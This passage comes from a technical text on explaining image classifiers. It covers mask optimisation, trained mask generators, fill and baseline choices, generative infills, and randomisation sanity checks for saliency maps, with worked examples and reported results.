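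To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros and then ones. Suppose half of the four cells should stay and the mask is (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The sorted values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) and the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), so the squared differences add up to 0.15. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the same total area as the target, but its squared differences add up to 1. The comparison therefore pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1 as well as pushing the mask towards the right area.

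Fong and colleagues make the weight on this penalty as large as the computation allows, so that the mask almost exactly meets the area target. The precise weight therefore hardly matters, unlike the value of the earlier λ.

Max-convolution builds smoothness into the mask itself. It places a soft-edged bump at every position, scales it by the mask value there, and takes the largest result at each pixel. With a bump of (0.5, 1, 0.5), a row of mask values (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). The centre stays at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would produce something like (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), which keeps no pixel fully. The mask can never change faster than the edge of the bump. In practice, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum, because the exact maximum passes a gradient to only one position at a time.

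The remaining choice is the mask's area. Fong and colleagues usually use the preservation game on the class score and compute a separate mask for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 steps for each. They then select the smallest area whose score reaches a set threshold, normally the score of the intact image. For the four-cell cat, keeping one cell gives a score of at most 2 and keeping two gives 3, so the selected area is two cells.

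By definition, no mask smaller than the extremal mask reaches the threshold. In practice, this claim covers only smooth masks, assumes that gradient descent has found the best one, and depends on the areas tested. If a 20% mask passes and a 10% mask fails, a 12% mask might have passed as well.

At 5% of the image, the masks picked out details such as the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, and at 20% they covered more of the object. Keeping about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Something in the other 85% must therefore lower the score, though the mask doesn't show where it is. Yi and colleagues criticise mask methods for showing only the regions that support the prediction.

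Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks consistently gave higher scores, up to the selected area. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The figure probably overstates how often this happens, because photographs with a selected area of 5% or 10% pass automatically. With the six areas above, they have at most one smaller mask, so there is no pair of different sizes to compare.

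The same search works on the channels inside a network. Fong and colleagues applied it to a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, using one mask value per channel. In one example, 25 channels were enough to match the original class score. Summing the selected channels' activations at each position gives a coarse map of the image, similar in form to Grad-CAM's.

### Networks that output a mask in one pass

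Six areas with 1,600 steps each take 9,600 forward and backward passes for one photograph. Dabkowski and Gal avoid this search by training a second network, the masking model, to produce the mask directly. It receives a photograph and a chosen class, and its output has to minimise

λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · area − log f_c(m) + λ₃ · f_c(1 − m)^λ₄

The last two terms combine both games by rewarding a high class probability for the kept part of the image and a low one for the rest. The exponent λ₄ is 0.3, so the loss still falls noticeably when an already small probability shrinks further. Lowering the remaining probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces this factor from 0.25 to 0.06, whereas with an exponent of 1 it would only fall from 0.01 to 0.0001.

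Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking model for each of three classifiers on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. Once trained, a model can mask more than 100 photographs a second without using the classifier. For GoogLeNet, boxes drawn around the model's masks had a localisation error of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which are optimised separately for each image.

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) train a network called the Explainer to output a mask for every class in a single pass. Its design is based on segmentation networks, which label every pixel. The training loss also combines the preservation and deletion games, but when the classifier is given only the image outside the mask, the loss rewards uncertainty about all classes instead of a low probability for one. The area term adapts the sorted comparison from extremal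 perturbations to allow any mask size between a minimum and a maximum.

They timed several methods on 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, with VGG-16 as the classifier:

| Method | Time for 210 photographs | Average per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | 11 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| RISE | 1 hour 15 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Extremal perturbations | 5 hours 57 minutes | 102 seconds |

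Training the Explainer took up to 12 hours on this dataset and up to two days on COCO, a larger one. If training takes 12 hours, the Explainer takes less total time than extremal perturbations after about 420 photographs, and less than RISE after about 2,000. It would never save a useful amount of time over Grad-CAM, so it would be preferable only if its maps were better. Each new classifier also requires training a new Explainer.

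*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) shows that a masking model can be trained on much less data. Its model has only two convolutional layers and reads the activations of the classifier's late layers instead of the photograph. When trained on ten photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the model had a localisation error of 38.5%, compared with 35.8% after full training. Covering many classes mattered more than having many examples of each, since training on 125 photographs from each of only 100 classes gave a worse result.

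### When the mask maker does the classifying

Optimising a mask separately for each image involves repeatedly testing the classifier on masked versions of that image. A model trained to produce masks predicts the result of such tests, and it may do so by learning to recognise objects. Its mask could then outline a dog neatly even if the classifier had relied on the surrounding grass to identify the dog.

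Training can teach a masking model to produce masks that don't reflect what the classifier sees. Dabkowski and Gal found that their model at first ignored the chosen class and always masked the main object. They fixed this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and penalising any mask the model produced for it. The penalty does not depend on the classifier's output, so if the classifier mistakes a lamp for a bottle, training still teaches the masking model to leave the bottle mask empty. They acknowledge that the model might have biases of its own.

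Stalder and colleagues also train the Explainer with the true labels. They argue that this helps it produce masks for objects the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier performs very well on its training data. Using the classifier's predictions instead would have required a threshold for deciding which classes it had predicted, but the predictions still seem the better choice for explaining errors.

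Their test of class separation can't rule out the problem. In photographs containing a cat, they kept only the part selected by the cat mask or the dog mask and recorded VGG-16's average probability for "cat". Without a mask, the average was 72.78%.

| Source of the mask | With the cat mask | With the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.55% | 6.33% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.74% | 8.99% |
| RISE | 49.61% | 41.89% |
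| Explainer design with Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.62% | 59.21% |

The Explainer's masks are clearly the most specific to their class. But if a photograph contains no dog, an empty dog mask is ideal for this test, because the classifier then receives an all-black image. A network that found cats and dogs by itself would get excellent results on this test.

Individual photographs give mixed evidence on whether the Explainer's masks reflect the classifier's behaviour. VGG-16 assigned a probability above 60% to "bottle" in a picture without one, and the Explainer marked a region for that class, so it had learned something about the classifier's mistakes. In rarer cases, its strongest mask was for a class that the classifier had not ranked highest, which is an error in an explanation of the classifier. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the Explainer may have become better than the classifier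 at detecting those objects.

Phang and colleagues' results show why accurate outlines aren't enough to establish that a mask explains a particular classifier. They trained one masking model against a fixed classifier and another against a changing pool of classifiers, which kept learning from masked images. The model trained on the pool had the lower localisation error, 35.8% against 39.7%, even though its masks were less tied to any particular classifier. It is trained to find everything that any classifier could use, so they warn that it may be inadequate for explaining a specific one.

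AHA, the 2026 method from Schinagl and colleagues, optimises the deletion and insertion measures and trains on the classifier's own responses. By default, its target is the class the classifier predicts, even if that prediction is wrong. Both measures depend on how the map ranks the regions. This ranking changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative, and AHA replaces it with a soft ranking in which a region can belong partly to several ranks.

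With two regions, a temperature of 0.1 and no added noise, importance values of 0.52 and 0.48 give the first region a weight of 55% in the top rank, and values of 0.9 and 0.1 give it 98%. A small change in the values now changes the ranking gradually, so gradient descent can optimise them.

AHA ranks square regions of 8 to 32 pixels instead of single pixels, because a pixel-level ranking could exploit the same kind of artefacts that Fong and Vedaldi found. The grid's size and position vary during training. The finished maps still follow object outlines closely, possibly due more to AHA's backbone than to the classifier. The backbone is a frozen copy of DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels that already contains much information about objects.

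After making its map, AHA can optionally adjust its output layers in a few gradient steps based on the classifier's responses to that photograph. On ViT-B/16, three steps took 0.547 seconds and improved deletion from 0.138 to 0.122 and insertion from 0.611 to 0.649. A method that optimises the same measures from scratch for each photograph took 13.6 seconds and scored 0.156 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion. Unlike the single-pass map, the refined map depends directly on the classifier's responses to the image. When a mask maker has no such step, two forward passes through the classifier, one on the kept part of the image and one on the removed part, will reveal a mask that misses the evidence.

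## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

To run a classifier on only part of an image, something has to fill the rest. Every removal method needs such a fill, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline for the same reason. All of these methods compare the photograph with a stand-in for absence, so changing the stand-in can change the map. With a mask m and a fill r, the classifier receives

x ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

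The fill appears wherever the mask is 0.

### Constant, noise and blur fills

Three simple fills are common:

constant: r_i = c

noise: r_i drawn at random, for example uniformly between 0 and 1

blur: r_i = Σ_j G_σ(i − j) x_j

In the blur formula, G_σ is a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1, and σ sets its width in pixels. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) compare replacing the removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, with random colours, and with a blur with σ = 10.

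A constant fill is easy to reproduce and removes all the detail in a region, but the constant may be a meaningful input to the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a value of 0 would indicate a dying patient rather than a missing measurement. In an image, a black square also introduces a shape with sharp edges.

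Filling with random noise doesn't favour any one colour, but a random value can be close to the original pixel, which makes that pixel seem unimportant. Averaging over many draws fixes this, but each filled image still has speckle that the network may respond to.

A blur adds few new edges and keeps the broad colours of the scene, so it removes less than the other two. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blurred entire ImageNet photographs with σ = 10 and could still roughly recognise the classes by eye. Blurring also biases the attribution map towards fine detail. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8. Only the two pixels at the edge change, so only they can receive any attribution, even if the classifier relies on the colour of the flat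 areas.

### The black-pixel problem

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses black objects because a black pixel equals its baseline and so gets zero attribution, even if the class depends on it. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the Inception V4 map for a photograph of a killer whale left out the animal's black parts. Gradient times input has the same problem when 0 encodes black. So does occlusion with black squares, because covering a black area with black changes nothing.

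A classifier that takes two pixels as input shows how much the baseline matters. Let its score be (1 − x1) + x2, so a black first pixel and a white second pixel each add 1. The image (0, 1) has the highest possible score, 2.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
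| Farthest values (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row passes the sum check, so the check can't be used to choose between them. Replacing pixels with grey treats the two pixels equally here, but the map would miss a grey object.

The last row shows the maximum-distance baseline, which gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its own. No pixel can equal its baseline, so the black-pixel problem disappears. But Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph. In the example, it is the exact negative of the image, which makes it an odd way to represent missing information.

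Another solution is to average over many baselines. Expected gradients, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues take from Erion and colleagues, draws a baseline x′ from a chosen distribution and a random point α on the line to the image, and repeats this k times:

EG_i = (1/k) Σ_j (x_i − x′_i⁽ʲ⁾) · ∂S_c/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾)

If the baselines are uniform noise, both pixels in the example get 0.5 on average. The baselines can also be training photographs, in which case absence means that the pixel could have come from any other picture. Each sample uses a new baseline, so 500 gradients cover 500 baselines, but the sum converges more slowly than in ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same number of gradients.

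Training photographs often make irrelevant background look too important, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline, and their deletion tests couldn't identify one, partly because the blur baseline did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring.

### Adding a constant to the data

The number 0 doesn't always stand for the same colour. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To compensate for a shift m, they changed the constant term of each unit in the first layer from b to b − w · m:

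w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit. Their gradient maps were also identical, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros each produced different maps for the two networks.

For example, if the score is 2x for a single pixel with value x, a white pixel has the value 1 in the original encoding and gets an attribution of 2, while a black pixel has the value 0 and gets 0. After the shift, the white pixel has the value 0 and gets 0, and the black pixel has the value −1 and gets −2. The baseline of zeros was a black image for the network with the original encoding and a white image for the network with the shifted one. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the two maps agreed, because that value shifted with the data.

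They then used a checkerboard as the shift, which changes some pixels more than others. After this shift, black no longer has the same value at every pixel, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline.

Kindermans and colleagues treat these results as failures of the methods, and propose that a reliable method must give the same map before and after such a shift. It seems fairer to attribute them to the choice of baseline. If the baseline receives the same shift as the photograph, x − x′ and every derivative on the path stay the same, and so does the map. Choosing the baseline as a picture and then preprocessing it in the same way as the photograph avoids the problem. "Fill with zeros" is an incomplete description of a fill, because the color that zero represents depends on the preprocessing.

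### Images unlike the training data

Even a carefully chosen colour may lower the score for reasons unrelated to what it covers, because a photograph with solid squares on it looks unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose a network with two classes, cat and maze, gives an image a cat score of 3 and a maze score of 0, so the cat probability is 0.95. If a pattern of black squares adds 4 to the maze score and doesn't change the cat score, the cat probability falls to 0.27. A removal method that records probabilities would then mark the covered regions as evidence for a cat, even if they contained only sky. Recording the cat score would avoid the error in this case, but unfamiliar squares can also lower the cat score.

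Jain and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by removing 16-by-16-pixel patches. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. For the ResNet, they blacked out the patches. For ViT-S, they dropped the patches' tokens before the first attention layer, and the remaining tokens kept their position information.

The ResNet's predictions changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Over the whole set, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, most of its new predictions were barely related to the original class. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or changed it to a related class, such as "sea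 slug" for the flatworm.

Replacing pixels with the average colour, a random colour or random noise caused problems for the ResNet similar to those caused by black. Blurring caused fewer problems, but it also removes less information. ViT-S still did far better than the ResNet when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping tokens, so much of the difference comes from the network rather than the removal method. Dropping tokens improved ViT-S's performance further.

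The effect also appears in attribution maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, they necessarily agreed perfectly, because the calculation uses no fill colour. Dropping tokens therefore avoids an arbitrary choice of colour, but this agreement doesn't show that the maps are right.

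When removing patches from a vision transformer, dropping their tokens is probably better than filling in their pixels, but it requires access to the inside of the network and works only when each patch is either fully present or fully absent. An optimised mask with values between 0 and 1 still needs a fill.

One remedy for a convolutional network is to train it on images with missing patches. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random, removing parts of an image affected it much less. But the map then explains the retrained network, not the original.

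### Filling the gap with a generative model

Chang and colleagues leave the classifier alone and make the fill realistic. They ask what the classifier would output if it hadn't seen a region R, and answer by averaging over the plausible contents of that region:

p(c | rest of image) = E[ p(c | rest of image, x̂_R) ]

A generative model produces each sample x̂_R, which replaces the removed pixels, from the rest of the image. The generator requires each pixel to be either present or missing, so it can't handle a half-removed pixel. FIDO therefore optimises a probability for each pixel, draws binary masks from these probabilities, and uses the generator to fill the gaps in each masked image. The final probabilities form the attribution map. One image takes about a minute on a single graphics card.

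They used the preservation game because the deletion game produced more artefacts. They suspect that deletion is too easy, since a stray pattern can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes.

The table gives their results for a ResNet on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. To compute Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, a program crops the photograph to a box around the marked region and enlarges the crop. The metric is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where a is the box's share of the image area and p is the class probability for the crop, so small crops with a high class probability score best. Lower is better in both columns.

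| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN, the strongest generator in the comparison, had the best score on the saliency metric but the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its masks pick out small informative parts, which needn't match a box drawn around the whole object. Their explanation is reasonable, and localisation is a poor test here because a centred box covering half of each photograph had an error of 46.9%, lower than all but one of the fills.

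Phang and colleagues tested the same GAN and a newer generator, DFNet, when training their masking models. The table shows the localisation error on 50,000 held-out photographs with a ResNet-50.

| Fill | Fixed classifier | Classifiers that keep learning from masked images |
|---|---|---|
| None (zeros) | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| Blur | 36.2% | 34.2% |
| GAN | 39.4% | 33.6% |
| DFNet | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Phang and colleagues found no major improvement in localisation from realistic fills. They suggest that a classifier that keeps training on masked images adapts to them, which makes a realistic fill less necessary. This can't explain why both generators localised worse than zeros with the fixed classifier. The GAN may have been held back because it had learned to fill only rectangular holes, but DFNet had learned to fill irregular ones. DFNet had the best saliency metric with the fixed classifier,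 at −0.03 compared with 0.08 for blur. In both studies, one generated fill had the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error.

### Restoring the evidence

A good generator may put back the evidence that the mask removed. For example, if a mask covers the middle of a dog, the generator may fill the gap with a dog's torso because that is the most plausible content.

In the four-cell example, suppose a generator has learned that an animal with one ear has two, and that animals with ears have fur. Removing either ear or the fur and filling the gap would then restore the original image. Occlusion would give a cat map of (0, 0, 0, 0), although the classifier uses the fur in cell 3. The preservation game could keep one ear alone, instead of one ear and the fur, because the generator would supply the rest.

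The mask has shrunk from two cells to one without any change in the classifier. Small masks from a strong generator may therefore reflect either what the classifier needs or what the generator can reconstruct. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the correct class kept a higher probability with generated fills than with simple ones. They consider this an advantage of the generators because random removal shouldn't destroy the object, but the same result would appear if the generators were redrawing the object.

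Replacing a region with a generated fill measures the information that the region adds to the rest of the image. This can understate the importance of a region that the classifier depends on heavily, if the generator can reconstruct that region from the rest of the image.

### Diffusion models

Recent work fills in the removed pixels with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses one to test maps rather than make them. It replaces the top-ranked 10% to 50% of the image with content from Stable Diffusion, prompted with the name of the classifier's second-choice class. If the map is faithful, the prediction should switch to that class.

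The prompt makes the generator less likely to restore the original object. But it also changes what the test measures, because the new content is evidence for another class. The classifier's prediction could switch because of the strength of what the generator added as well as the loss of what it covered.

Cohen and colleagues rescaled the scores, then measured the distance between the average for real maps and the average for randomly chosen pixels. For a ResNet-50, the distance was 0.49 with Stable Diffusion, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with the average colour. For a vision transformer, it was 0.57 with Stable Diffusion and 0.54 with the average colour, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that crude fills affect transformers less. The fill may not fully explain the improvement on the ResNet, because the Stable Diffusion test also requires the prediction to switch to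 one particular class, while the other tests accept any change.

Stable Diffusion fills in scattered single pixels badly, so Cohen and colleagues replace whole patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They replace at most 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often adds another object. For the ResNet, they could use only 661 ImageNet classes as prompts, because the classifier didn't reliably recognise the generator's pictures of the others.

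*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion in a way closer to occlusion. To find hidden triggers planted in a classifier, it replaces one segment of the image at a time and records whether the prediction changes. For low-resolution images it uses a simpler fill, on the grounds that diffusion would add computation for little benefit.

A classifier can use generated content as evidence. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) compares classifiers for broken pieces of wall painting. One of them received images in which a generator had filled in the area around the fragment, and 28.4% of its positive attribution fell on that area, compared with 9.6% and 10.6% for the two classifiers without generated content.

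One way to check whether the generator affects the result is to repeat the experiment with a second one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to compare how people and vision-language models describe them. It remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of generator, and the main gap between people and models remained. The paper also warns that a generator may alter parts of the picture outside the mask. Copying the original pixels back into those areas would correct this.

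### A procedure for reporting the fill

1. State the fill or baseline as a picture, with its colour, blur width or generator and prompt, and say whether it goes in before or after preprocessing.
2. Cover a few random patches of background and look at the predicted classes. If they turn into mazes and jigsaw puzzles, try another fill. On a vision transformer, drop the tokens if possible.
3. Make the map again with a second fill that has a different weakness, such as a blur after black. For a dark object, include a light fill. If the fill is a generated one, compare it with a simple fill as well as with another generator.
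4. Take the top 20% of pixels in each map and divide the number in both selections by the number in either. Two random selections would give about 0.11, so a value near that means the fill largely determines the map.
5. Report the regions that appear in both maps as the result. List any region that appears in only one map together with the fill that produced it, and look at the filled image before deciding what the region means.

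## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Two maps of the same prediction can disagree even when researchers report every choice they made in producing them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Viewers can't tell which map to trust by looking, because they tend to prefer the one that marks the parts of the image they would have used themselves. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by altering the network, altering the image, or building a task where they already know the answer.

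### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from the idea that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Their weight test has four steps:

1. Make the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make the map again.
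3. Continue downwards, randomising one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies both versions to Inception v3, randomised in 17 blocks, and to small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The label test compares the maps from two networks. One is trained on the correct labels, and the other is trained on the same images with the labels shuffled, until it predicts the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. It can only do this by memorising them, so it does no better than chance on new images. If both networks give the same map for an image, the map doesn't depend on how images relate to labels. For example, if the maps for CT scans stayed the same after a network was retrained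 on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not explain what links a scan to its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one for signed attributions and one for absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps in brightness, contrast and pattern, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Ignoring the sign can turn a negative correlation into a positive one. If the original map is (3, −2, 1, 0) and the new one is (−3, 2, 1, 0), the signed values have a rank correlation of −0.8, but the absolute values have a rank correlation of 1.

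In the weight test, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation largely reconstructs the image. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. On Inception v3, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks were randomised. The absolute values of the original and new maps stayed highly correlated, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

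The label test, which used a network trained on shuffled labels, gave similar results. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign in places but kept the shape of the digit.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the weight test depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps were among the most similar to the originals, level with those of guided backpropagation, which failed. The measure also mattered when Jeanneret and colleagues ran the test on their redesigned transformer in 2025, where Pearson correlation showed more similarity than rank correlation. They take the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses, which is too strong a conclusion. A map that stays the same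 with random weights can't help find a fault in the trained ones, but a map that changes may still mark the wrong region, and even a cat map mislabelled "dog" would pass the test.

### Why the picture survives in some maps

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. For a four-pixel image (0, 0, 1, 1), the random gradients (0.3, −0.5, 0.8, −0.2) and (−0.7, 0.1, −0.4, 0.6) give the products (0, 0, 0.8, −0.2) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.6). Both products are zero for the first two pixels and nonzero for the last two, although the gradients are unrelated. On handwritten digits, where the background is 0, this multiplication is enough to make the digit appear in the map.

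Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication. After the top three layers of an Inception network were randomized, the maps without it looked random, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the ordinary version. In a text classifier, both versions changed, partly because each word's attribution sums many values that cancel. They recommend comparing the map with and without the multiplier. This needs no extra gradient computation, since Integrated Gradients already computes the averaged derivatives, but the attributions without the multiplier no longer add up to the change in score.

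Edges can also get into a map without multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with one random 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Each pixel affects nine filter positions, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights at the positions where the ReLU is active. In a flat area, the same positions are active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the derivative. The gradient map of this untrained network therefore traces the edges in the picture.

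Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the shape of a handwritten 3 disappears when the network has learned from random labels. This removes a misleading outline, but replacing the map with noise would also remove it.

### When the task confounds the test

Suppose a picture contains only one digit. A good map for the trained network marks the digit. An untrained network also responds mostly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else, so its map marks the digit too. The two maps are similar, but neither is wrong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the weight test, and that ImageNet photographs with a single centred object may have the same problem.

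They built tasks where a trained network should use different parts of the image from an untrained one. In the simplest task, half of the digits lacked their bottom half, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, an image could contain a digit and a drawn shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps marked the object it was trained to identify.

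The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Five of the ten classes determined the label and the other five were distractors. The maps marked both halves when the ResNet18 was untrained or had been trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After the network was trained on the pairs, the maps marked only the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave this result, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

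Yona and Greenfeld correct the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. Zheng and colleagues' results also support this correction, since the guided maps of their trained VGG-16 kept a bird but lost the leaves around it. The new tasks are harder to pass than Yona and Greenfeld suggest, because an edge detector would mark the baboon as clearly as the espresso. However, they compare maps of different networks, whereas guided backpropagation does badly when the comparison is between classes in one network. The evidence is also mainly example pictures. The network for the photograph pairs was right only about 77% of the time, so for some images the "correct" half may not be the half it used.

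### Noise does well, and early layers remain

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One factor of SSIM for a pair of patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances in the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, this factor is simply the covariance. Two maps that share some real structure, with a covariance of 0.5, score 0.5. Two maps of unrelated noise score about 0, which counts as the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove that among patches with fixed means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. The weight test therefore can't separate a method's response to the random weights from its own noise, and plain gradients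 are noisy even in a trained network.

They also point out that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the test randomises layers from the top, because the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, whatever their weights.

The four-cell classifier with a layer of ear, fur and snout detectors shows this. Its cat score weights their outputs by (2, 1, 0). If randomisation changes these weights to (−1, 3, 0.5), the gradient map changes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 0.5). The ears are blank in both maps because they are still past the cap, and colouring them in the second map to make it look different would misrepresent the derivative.

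Networks with skip connections retain even more of their original behaviour when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still correlated, because the signal could bypass the random weights. Randomising one layer near the output left the maps largely the same, as it should when the network has barely changed.

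Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did badly in the weight test, but clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a patch test, which replaces patches of the image with blur and records the output. They take this as a reason to doubt the weight test, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the patch test, since a neat outline of the object shows which patches to blur even if it didn't come from the network's decision. Their narrower conclusion is well supported. The weight test can expose a map that doesn't depend on the network, but the amount a map changes in the test is not a sound basis for ranking methods.

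Recent papers often apply the test in its weakest form. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), which classifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, randomised the classifier's head and last stage and found by eye that the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) did the same and found the same result. Grad-CAM builds its map from the activations of that last stage and from derivatives that pass back through the head, so randomising both was almost certain to change the map.

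### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common numerical test alters the image instead of the network. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE together with two scores. The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Record the probability of the chosen class for the intact image.
2. Set the pixels with the highest attributions to zero, a fixed number at a time.
3. Record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left.
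5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area means the probability fell early, so the top-ranked pixels mattered. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a high area is better.

The insertion and deletion scores use different fills. Insertion starts from a blurred image because the classifier might mistake an oval patch restored to a plain canvas for a balloon. In deletion, blurring a small region often changes little because the classifier can infer the missing detail from its surroundings, so Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant fill instead.

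Their results for ImageNet's validation photographs were:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE was best in every column, and three runs with different random masks on ResNet50 varied by less than 0.001. The random choice of masks therefore does not explain the ranking, but its meaning is less clear.

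### What the area can't distinguish

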